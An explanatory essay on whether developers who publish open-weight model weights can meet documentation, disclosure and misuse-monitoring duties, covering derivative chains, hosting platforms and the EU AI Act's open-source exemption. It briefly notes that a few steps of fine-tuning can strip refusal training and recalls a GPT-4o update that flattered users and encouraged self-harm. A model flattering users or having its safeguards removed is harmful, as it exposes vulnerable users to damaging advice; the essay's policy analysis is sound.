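# Can developers who release open-weight AI models meet duties that assume they know who deploys them?

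## Open-weight release and the people between a model's maker and its users

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more. They determine what the model does with any input, so whoever has them can run the model and change it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China publish weights, as do Meta and Nvidia in the United States. Other developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

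Many rules for AI developers assume that a developer knows its customers, can contact them, and can cut them off. Those rules fit developers who sell access to a model better than developers who publish its weights, because the latter usually cannot name most of the people running the model. Whether a developer who publishes weights can still meet those duties depends a good deal on what happens to the weights between publication and use.

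People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition is widely used, also requires detailed information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none meets that requirement. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore test the model at length without learning what data it was trained on.

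### How people change a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs a lot of hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, at 3.25 terabytes. Low-rank adaptation needs much less, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If the original model has a grid of weights W, with d rows and k columns, the modified model uses W + BA instead. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 and an r of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers rather than about 16.8 million.

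Compression makes a model cheaper to run. The most common form, quantization, stores each weight less precisely. Llama 3.1 405B takes up at least 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 405 at 8 bits. Pruning removes some weights. Either method can reduce performance. Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same structure, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no training.

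Anyone who does one of these things is a modifier, and the resulting model, made by changing another model's weights, is a derivative. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes without the modifier intending it.

### Two ways to supply a model

A developer who sells access to a model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests through accounts. The developer can check customers' identities, log their requests, limit the volume, filter the answers and suspend accounts. It can also fix the model for everyone at once, because everyone uses the same copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users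 excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year.

This control is limited because a developer knows the company that holds the account, but not necessarily that company's customers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, concedes that closed developers have only a narrow view of how people end up using their models. But a developer who sees or hears of misuse can still stop serving the account.

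A releaser instead uploads the weights to a hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, where people can download them. The releaser usually also posts a licence and a model card, which describes the model's uses, limits, tests and known risks. The releaser may add a filter that screens inputs and outputs, but a user who runs the model can leave it out. Many releasers also sell access to the same model, and they keep all the usual controls over those paying customers.

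### From publication to use

Suppose firm A releases a general-purpose language model. B fine-tunes it for writing medical notes and uploads the result. C compresses B's version to run on cheaper hardware and uploads the compressed version. Clinic D, which A has never heard of, downloads C's file and runs it on its own server. A is the releaser, B and C are modifiers, and D is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use.

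The chain starts when B downloads the model, which requires no contract or conversation with A. Copies spread quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, recorded about 410,000 downloads within its first month. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that people download models from ModelScope as well as Hugging Face, that cloud companies store their own copies, and that a firm can download a model once and then run it internally on a large scale. A can therefore learn little from download counts about who the deployers are.

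Modifying a model and re-uploading it, as C does, is common, and the resulting models account for a large share of downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a new layer of intermediaries between the makers of base models and their users. Three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models into more efficient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the last year of the data. Among the most popular models, quantized ones drew 12.2% of downloads in 2025, models fine-tuned by methods that need little compute, such as low-rank adaptation, drew 8.8%, and merged ones drew 1.3%.

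Re-uploading also obscures where a model came from. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag a model with its parent, and Lambert and Brand use these tags to count derivatives. They exclude files that someone has merely converted to the formats popular for running models at home or in the office, since these would inflate the count. That is reasonable for measuring how much fine-tuning goes on, but if C used one of those formats, the count would omit the file D actually runs.

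The biggest models are expensive to run, so many users go to an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own computers and sells access. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed for Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, even for its 8-bit version. The host has accounts and logs and can suspend users, much as A could have if it had kept the weights private, but it may have no reason to share any of this with A. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most heavily used models in August 2026, by volume of text processed, were open-weight. That figure overstates the business of independent hosts, because some of the requests go to the releasers' own paid services, and it covers only one marketplace.

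Other companies build the model into products. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in China's *People's Daily* (人民日报), describes two examples. The screen manufacturer BOE built a system on a Chinese open model and uses it in its factories. Singapore's national AI programme developed Sea-Lion v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, from Alibaba's Qwen. A worker on a BOE production line or a Sea-Lion user in Jakarta need not know which model the system is built on.

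The model can also be used privately. Once C's file is on the clinic's server, D can disconnect the server from the internet and the model will work as before, but nobody outside the clinic will get a log. Tse and colleagues write that the releaser can then no longer observe deployments, identify patterns of abuse, or trace a particular misuse to its source.

### Why a releaser cannot take a model back

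Weights are ordinary files that anyone with a copy can run without A's permission and without notifying A, so A cannot switch them off. A can delete its page, and the hosting platform can remove other copies it finds, which makes the model harder to get. Casper and colleagues accept that this helps, but find no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Deleting A's page would also not remove B's and C's versions, which are under their own accounts. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a private model's weights later but cannot make published weights private again.

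Repairs face a similar difficulty. If A fixes a fault and publishes a new version, D doesn't benefit until B has fine-tuned that version, C has compressed the result and D has replaced its file. Any of them may decline, have lost interest in the project, or never hear of the fault. Supporters of open release do not dispute this. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on open-weight models, but grants that a developer cannot recall one after download.

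### How large the ecosystem is

Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by late November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's autumn report. In the summer edition of the same report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

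A great many derivatives are therefore built on a few base models, and Qwen has the most. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. By the autumn report the total had passed 170,000, consistent with that rate. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were over 300,000, roughly twice Hugging Face's count. On either count, no team at Alibaba could track what each modifier has done.

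Download totals vary even more with the method of counting. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million cumulative Qwen downloads by March 2026, for the models they track. Fortune reported more than 3 billion in the six months to August. China's industry ministry, in the *People's Daily* article, gives a total of over 10 billion for all Chinese open models. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so these numbers are best read as orders of magnitude.

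The leading open-weight models in late 2026 are mostly Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K3 and newer K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The American companies Thinking Machines, Nvidia and Meta also released open-weight models in the autumn. According to the autumn report, the best open models reach a given score two to five months after the best closed ones, though the gap depends heavily on the task. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

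A, which releases the model, may well be a Chinese company, and B, which modifies it, a large American one. Most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models they had fine-tuned, compressed, converted or adapted to particular hardware.

### What open release is good for

The case for publishing weights is substantial. Open weights let clinic D use a model without patient records leaving the building. Researchers can examine a model's internals and check its developer's claims, which access through a company's servers often does not allow. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that open-weight models made up 59.3% of model uses in research papers that drew on more than one model family. Small developers can start from a capable model rather than train their own, and can adapt it to languages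 and trades that the big companies neglect. Open models are also often cheaper. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task on DeepSWE, compared with $13.41 for Claude Fable 5, and scored nearly the same. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can run open models on their own systems when responding to an attack, and that open release spreads power over AI beyond a few companies and countries. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which judges that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

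### Three duties

The duties in question are documentation, disclosure of known risks, and misuse monitoring. Documentation means telling the people who build on a model what it is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Disclosure means warning them about known dangers, including those the developer discovers after release. Misuse monitoring means watching how people use the model and acting against those who do harm with it.

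They call for different amounts of knowledge and control. A can write a model card without knowing that D exists, although the card describes A's model and D runs a version that B and C have altered. If A later finds that the model confuses the names of two drugs, it can publish a warning, but it cannot contact the clinic directly or be sure that the model still has the fault after B's fine-tuning. Monitoring would require A to see what D's staff type into a machine on D's premises, and to be able to stop them. Tse and colleagues ran into the same problem when they adapted an earlier risk framework to open-weight models, because many of its protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

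## What it means to know one's deployers

A rule that tells a developer to warn, supervise or cut off its deployers may assume any of five things:

1. The developer knows who the deployer is.
2. It has a way to reach the deployer, such as an email address.
3. It knows what the deployer uses the model for.
4. It knows how the deployer, or someone before it, has changed the model.
5. It can stop the deployer from using the model.

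A developer may be able to identify a deployer, contact it, see what it does or stop it, and can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a developer that learns from a newspaper that a hospital has misused its model knows who the deployer is and what it did, but still cannot stop it. Duties also differ in which abilities they require. Sending warnings requires a way to contact deployers, whereas policing misuse requires being able to see what they do and stop them.

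Firm A, from the earlier example, has none of the five for clinic D, which runs C's compressed copy of B's medical model. For comparison, clinic E buys access to a closed model from its developer, and clinic F buys access to the same model through a cloud company.

| What the developer has | Clinic D (open weights, own server) | Clinic E (closed model, bought directly) | Clinic F (closed model, bought through a cloud company) |
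|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No | Yes | Only the cloud company may have it |
| A way to reach it | No | Yes | Through the cloud company |
| Knowledge of its use | No | Yes, if the contract lets the developer keep logs | Often none |
| Knowledge of changes to the model | No | Yes for the weights, no for the software around them | Much the same as for E |
| Power to stop it | No | Yes | Yes, through the cloud company |

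### What closed developers see

A closed developer may not know its customers' own customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are running, treats the developer, deployer, end user and fine-tuner as separate parties, any of whom may be dishonest. Fifteen of the survey's twenty mechanisms rest on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari finds that they are ready only if the deployer cooperates. A deployer can, for example, lie about which model it is running.

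The developer sees even less of clinic F. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through its Bedrock service. According to *Data retention* in AWS's Bedrock documentation, AWS does not pass customers' prompts or the models' answers to the developers. For most models, AWS doesn't review this traffic itself. Anthropic requires human review for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, so AWS stores their traffic for up to 30 days and may review it. Anthropic still does not receive it.

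AWS also stores suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS serves all of these models itself, so it could presumably monitor them equally well. Whether it does so probably depends on what the developer asks for.

Anthropic keeps control over access to its models and can have all users cut off without knowing who they are. InfoQ (2026) reported that in June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 became available, Anthropic asked AWS to end access for every user of that model and of Claude Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive.

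A closed developer can also change its terms to see more of how its models are used, though customers may resist. Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic kept prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so it is not enough to check each exchange and then discard it. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse the data and send any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee reviews them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat under pressure and notes that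 OpenAI had announced a similar system a month earlier.

Closed developers therefore often know little about how their models are used, partly because their customers don't want them to know more. But they can still filter requests as they arrive and withdraw service. Anthropic keeps both powers under *Covered Models*, the policy for its most capable models, even for customers whose data it does not retain.

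### What a releaser can learn

A knows some of its deployers. Customers of its paid service have accounts, and a company that signs a support contract will give a name and an address. A can also require people to fill in a form before they download the model. On Hugging Face, anyone requesting access to a model gated in this way must share a username and an email address, and the releaser can add more questions, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. The platform grants access to individuals rather than organisations, so A may learn that someone with a personal email address has the model without learning that she works for a hospital group.

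The releaser can approve each request by hand or let the platform approve them automatically, which is the default in Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*. The releaser can also withdraw approval later, which blocks further downloads but doesn't remove files the user already has. In the example, A would have learned about B from a form, but not about C or D, who downloaded from other people's pages.

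Without a form, A has only download statistics, which contain no names. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts requests to its servers for a particular file, usually a small configuration file, and users send no information about themselves. Even a request that only checks the file's details counts as a download. Longpre and colleagues note that OPT-125M, an old Meta model, has many downloads but hardly any users, because vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically fetches it during its software tests. To reduce such distortions, they counted each user at most once a day and, for many of their comparisons, ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

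Releasers can pay for more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan that gives an organisation a record of every request for its models. Each record includes the time, country, region or city, the software that made the request, and an irreversibly scrambled version of the user's ID or internet address. A could use these records to see that the same account keeps returning, or that demand in Brazil has doubled, but it could not use them to contact anyone. The records also cover only A's own pages, so D's download appears in C's statistics instead, if C pays for them.

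Lists of derivatives help a developer find people who have modified its model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, shows 146 recorded derivatives of a single IBM model, Granite 3.1. IBM could contact the accounts behind them. But uploaders decide whether to name a parent model, and nobody checks what they enter. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that uploaders named a parent for only 29.6% of 1.92 million models. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share with a parent left out is below 70.4%.

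Software can sometimes identify a derivative's unlisted parent model by comparing weights. *modelDNA* (2026) presents one such tool and treats a false accusation as a worse error than a missed match, which is sensible if a releaser might act on the result. But the tool needs the derivative's weights, and D has not uploaded anything. Derivative lists show who has changed a model and shared the result, but provide very little information about who has deployed it.

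### Notice, inquiry and foreseeability

How much A's ignorance matters depends on how the duty is written. If the law requires direct notice, sent to identified recipients, A cannot comply for D. If public notice is enough, A doesn't need to know that D exists. Open-source software projects have long worked this way. When someone privately reports a security hole in Drupal, a program for running websites, its security team prepares a fix, publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. D might miss an advisory from A, especially if D doesn't know that its medical model descends from A's.

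Laws also differ in how much they require a developer to find out about its deployers. Under an actual-knowledge standard, A must act only on what it knows. If D emails A to say that the model confuses two drugs, A has actual knowledge of the fault and of one deployer, which it would not have had without the email. This standard is easy to apply, but it rewards a developer for not looking. A could decide against a download form so that it never learns who its users are. A duty to inquire removes that reward by requiring A to take certain steps, such as checking public derivatives or reading its access records. The duty needs a limit, because A cannot find a server that has no internet connection, however much it inquires.

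A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have expected something of the kind, even without knowing who would cause it or suffer it. A does not know which modifiers will remove its model's safeguards, but it can be confident that some will. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear proportionate liability for foreseeable harms, and cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, as a precedent. Under such a rule, A could not defend itself by saying that it did not know about D.

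### The argument from inability

Opponents of duties on releasers often make an argument that has three premises:

1. The duty requires a certain kind of knowledge of deployers or control over them.
2. Publishing the weights removes that knowledge or control.
3. Nothing replaces it at a tolerable cost.

Some critics conclude that developers who release open-weight models cannot meet a duty that assumes they know who deploys them. An early version of this argument appeared in a 2024 Tech Policy Press article criticising SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers to take measures against the misuse or modification of their models for certain harmful purposes. The article objected that developers of open models have limited control over what others do with them. GitHub and several allies raised a similar objection in 2026 to a California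 proposal that would make developers revoke licences.

Only some duties require developers to know or control who uses their models. A duty to suspend abusive users requires control over their access. A duty to "inform deployers" may require a list of their addresses or only a web page, and a legislature can specify which. Clearer drafting could therefore make some seemingly impossible duties possible for open-weight developers to meet.

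The second premise is true of any downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes open release of the most capable models, says the loss applies only to that copy. A keeps its usual powers over customers of its own service.

The premise also assumes that the developer would have had the knowledge if it had kept the weights private, which is often doubtful for knowledge of use. A regulator who accepts that Anthropic never sees clinic F's prompts has little reason to object merely because A never sees clinic D's. A better objection is that AWS can monitor clinic F and suspend its account, while nobody outside clinic D can monitor it or cut off its access.

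The third premise is the hardest to assess, because whether a burden is tolerable depends on who bears it. Download forms take users' time and require them to give up some privacy, while checks by a hosting platform cost the platform money. Anthropic's customers found even 30 days of data retention too burdensome, and Anthropic doesn't release its model weights. It is easier to judge how much the available substitutes can do.

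### Which safety measures survive release

Tse and colleagues examined this in November 2026, when they adapted a framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab. At each stage, from identifying risks to governing them, they found the steps that rely on the developer's control after release, explained where that reliance makes the steps fail for open-weight models, and proposed replacements.

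Some measures fail completely for open-weight models because they require control of the interface between the user and the model. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on measures of this kind. It called for checking customers' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deploy it.

Other measures still work, but less well. Refusal training stays in the weights, though someone can often remove it with a few steps of fine-tuning. An optional filter can still prevent accidents and gives honest deployers something to build on. In place of direct monitoring, Tse and colleagues suggest watching how people abuse comparable closed models, inspecting published derivatives, and sharing incident reports. These methods might reveal that criminals have started using open models for a new kind of fraud, but they would not identify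 the criminals or let the releaser stop them. The framework describes monitoring of open-weight models as still "methodologically underdeveloped".

Work that a developer finishes before release does not depend on controlling the model afterward. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, fine-tune its own model for harmful purposes to see how bad the result is, document what it finds, and decide how widely to release the weights. These measures leave gaps, since a model that never learned about a dangerous subject may still be able to use a textbook on it that someone puts in the prompt.

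Tse and colleagues assign identity checks and usage monitoring to hosting platforms and deployers. They also want developers to set stricter limits on what they release. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one, because the developer must judge the model by what someone with ample resources could modify it to do. They recommend restricted or staged release for intermediate risks and suspending release for the highest risks.

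The framework accepts the second premise for downloaded copies but only part of the third. It finds no replacement for the power to stop a user, and only weak replacements for knowledge of use. These admissions are somewhat credible because Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes frontier models and has no interest in exaggerating what it cannot do. But Z.ai's interest as a developer is also a reason for caution about the claim that the burden of managing risk moves to users and communities. The framework says it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model to do harm.

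### When the releaser chose the inability

If the argument succeeds for some duty, and A cannot meet it, lawmakers might conclude that they should change the duty or that A should not have published the weights.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should reflect a party's "actual knowledge and control". His example is a California law that requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age when setting up an account and to pass an age range to applications. Apple or Microsoft can do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, which may have no central accounts. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the rules to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater wants each duty to fall on someone who can carry it out, rather than a general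 exemption for open projects.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, takes a similar view in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would hold model developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, distributors for showing where files came from and that they are intact, product builders for what the system can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and a bar may be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk. On this view, clinic D is responsible for letting a model prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval, because A had no say in that.

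The obvious objection is that A gave up its control deliberately. A pharmacist who leaves medicines on a park bench can't excuse her failure to check prescriptions by saying she doesn't know who took them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* applies this reasoning to the most capable models, arguing that their developers should keep the weights private because they know before release that they will lose the means to respond to misuse. It would still allow open release of less capable models, to preserve the benefits.

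Giving the model away does not obviously help A either. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, compares open-source code with donated food. At common law, a donor's charity did not affect liability, and legislatures later created only limited protections. Choi is writing about liability after something goes wrong, which is easier to reconcile with open release than a duty to supervise strangers is.

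Another precedent is the GNU General Public License, a well-known free software licence that treats some legal conflicts as a reason not to distribute software. Under section 7 of version 2 and section 12 of version 3, someone who cannot satisfy both the licence and their other legal obligations may not distribute the software at all. A 2026 letter on California's AI Transparency Act, published by the Software Freedom Conservancy, cites both sections.

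Slater and Buytaert could best reply that the loss of control also produces many of the benefits, including the privacy of D's patient records. If giving up control were always a fault, releasing any open-source program would be a fault too. A ban may also achieve little if others keep publishing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* supports liability but argues that closing access alone pushes the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. Because many leading open-weight models come from China, a strict American or European duty might remove only the releasers most likely to obey it.

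The best opposing reply starts from Buytaert's own principle. If responsibility follows control, A has a great deal of responsibility just before it publishes the weights, when it alone can decide what happens to them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything a developer does before release matters more because release is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should meet current risk assessment standards before releasing any model. Buytaert largely agrees. He accepts that release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control, and would let governments block it if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would materially reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

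The two sides agree that A should be held accountable for its decision to publish. They differ most over duties that matter only after publication. The strength of the objection to A's position on these depends on who else can perform them and how bad the harm could be. Clinic D can supervise its own staff, so it matters little that A cannot. But if someone removes a model's safeguards and uses it in private to plan an attack, no one else can supervise that use. The case for holding A accountable for publishing is then much stronger, and it is strongest if the model adds substantially to what the attacker could have done without it.

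## Documentation for people who build on a model

Most of the work of documenting a model happens before release, so not knowing who will deploy it should hinder a developer less in this duty than in sending warnings or monitoring use. The EU AI Act is a useful test because it sets out the documentation duty in detail and treats many open-weight developers differently from others.

### What the EU AI Act requires

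The Act's rules apply to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market. Offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market, even from outside the EU, according to a European Commission FAQ. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that many operations.

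The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for these providers:

1. Keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.
2. Give information to "downstream providers", the companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
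4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Clinic D is most interested in the information for downstream providers. D probably counts as one if its own staff connected C's file to the clinic's record system. If D bought a finished product, the vendor is the downstream provider and D is only a user.

Developers must give downstream providers enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which are mostly practical details, including the tasks the model is for, its licence and acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of weights, the maximum size of its inputs, the software and infrastructure it needs, and the type and origin of its training data. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute,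 requires the regulator's file to also include the reasons for the main design choices, how the developer obtained and selected its data, any methods for detecting bias in the data, and the computing power and energy used.

Annex XII has no line for test results or known failures. A developer could fill in every line and still leave D unaware that the model confuses two drugs. Only the general requirement about capabilities and limitations covers such a fault, and it is so vague that it is hard to enforce.

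Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the Code includes a form based on the annexes. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Downstream providers are given only a range for the model's size, such as 100 to 500 billion weights, while the AI Office gets a more exact figure. Downstream providers also get a general description of how the developer cleaned its data, but only the authorities can request the developer's description of how it looked for bias. The form has no item for evaluation results.

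Two details of the form fit open-weight models badly. Evidence that a file is authentic, such as a hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does), goes only to the authorities, although anyone who downloads a copy from a stranger has more use for it. A developer may also write "N/A" under intended uses if describing or restricting them would conflict with the licence. A model whose licence permits any use could therefore reach someone who builds on it without a statement of its intended uses, though a separate item on the form covers the kinds of system it suits.

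The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, also requires signatories to publish contact details. A downstream provider can request further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. Signatories must update the documentation when relevant facts change and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

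A can do all of this without finding D. A can put the documentation and a contact address on a web page, and D can write if it needs more. Writing would also identify D to A, though A might still be unable to answer. For example, if D asks how often C's compressed file gets dosages wrong, A would have to download and test the file, and the Code probably doesn't oblige A to investigate other people's versions.

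### The open-source exemption

Many releasers owe less than this because Article 53(2) exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from keeping a file for the regulator and from informing downstream providers. Those based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data and cooperate with the authorities.

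The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the reasoning. The Act treats a model as already highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The copyright and training-data duties remain because publishing weights may reveal little about either.

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, as Meta has done in its Llama licences. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

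The developer also can't charge for the model. It may sell optional services alongside it, so A's paid service is no obstacle. But it can't require people to buy support to get the weights, or charge businesses while letting academics use the model for free.

The Commission applies the same reasoning to personal data, which gives a releaser that wants to stay clearly within the rules some reason not to ask who its users are. A may verify users as a safety measure if it doesn't discriminate unfairly. But if people must provide personal data to get the model, the Commission treats this like a payment unless A uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. If A collected email addresses through a download form to warn people about faults, it might have to argue that a warning about drug names concerns "security". If A's sales team also used the list, A would probably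 lose the exemption.

Under the publication condition, exempt developers must publish usage information along with the weights. The Commission expects this information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. A good model card would satisfy this. The exemption therefore replaces a duty to inform certain companies with a condition that the developer inform everyone, which suits A's situation well. The condition is also more explicit about limitations than Annex XII is.

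D loses something in the exchange, because the condition does not expressly require A to keep the information current and gives D no right to an answer within 14 days. The AI Office also has no technical file to request under Article 53. If A's card omitted limitations, A would presumably fail the condition and owe the ordinary duties, but D would have to argue this to the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

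The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can add others. A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of one. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. A large and influential open-weight model can therefore escape the presumption, and its developer can keep the exemption if the licence qualifies and the Commission does not intervene.

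A developer that loses the exemption must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Its file for the AI Office must describe its evaluations and their results, as well as any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). But Annex XII stays the same, so D has no specific right to those results, even for the riskiest models.

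### Amendments and enforcement in late 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. The amendments did not change these documentation rules. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks changed passages, and none of them are in Article 53.

The Omnibus did affect some deployers by postponing the duties for one large group of high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That group includes tools that rank emergency patients by urgency, but probably not a tool that only drafts medical notes. A cannot say in a model card which rules apply to D, because the same model file could power either tool.

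Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office does not seem to have made information for downstream companies an early priority. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the office expects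 developers to have already drafted their documentation and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Mätzler has seen the process directly because his firm represents AI developers before the regulator. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Those companies can complain to the European Commission themselves. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The complainant must identify itself, explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give reasons for its complaint. D could complain if it knew that its model came from A, but the complaint would fail if A were exempt and had met the publication condition.

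### What A's model card can tell clinic D

Some of the information a deployer needs is the same for everyone, so the original developer can write it once. The rest depends on what intermediate developers did to the model or on how the deployer uses it.

| What D wants to know | Can A's card help? | Who can supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Where the original training data came from | Yes | Nobody else |
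| What data B used for fine-tuning | No | B |
| How A's model scored on medical tests | Yes | Nobody else is needed |
| How C's compressed version scores | No | C or D, by repeating the tests |
| Whether the model confuses drug names | Yes, for A's version | D, by checking its own file |
| How much memory the file needs | Only for A's version | C |
| How often it makes mistakes in D's notes | No | D |
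| Whether a doctor must check each note | General advice only | D |

Suppose A's card reports that the model copied every drug name correctly in 99.5% of test notes. B's fine-tuning may have raised that figure, and C's compression may have lowered it. If it still holds and D produces 200 notes a day, about one a day will contain a wrong drug name. A doctor who reads each note before signing it may catch the error, but nobody will if D's software sends the drug list straight to a pharmacy. The same error rate is much more dangerous in the second case, and A knows nothing about D's software.

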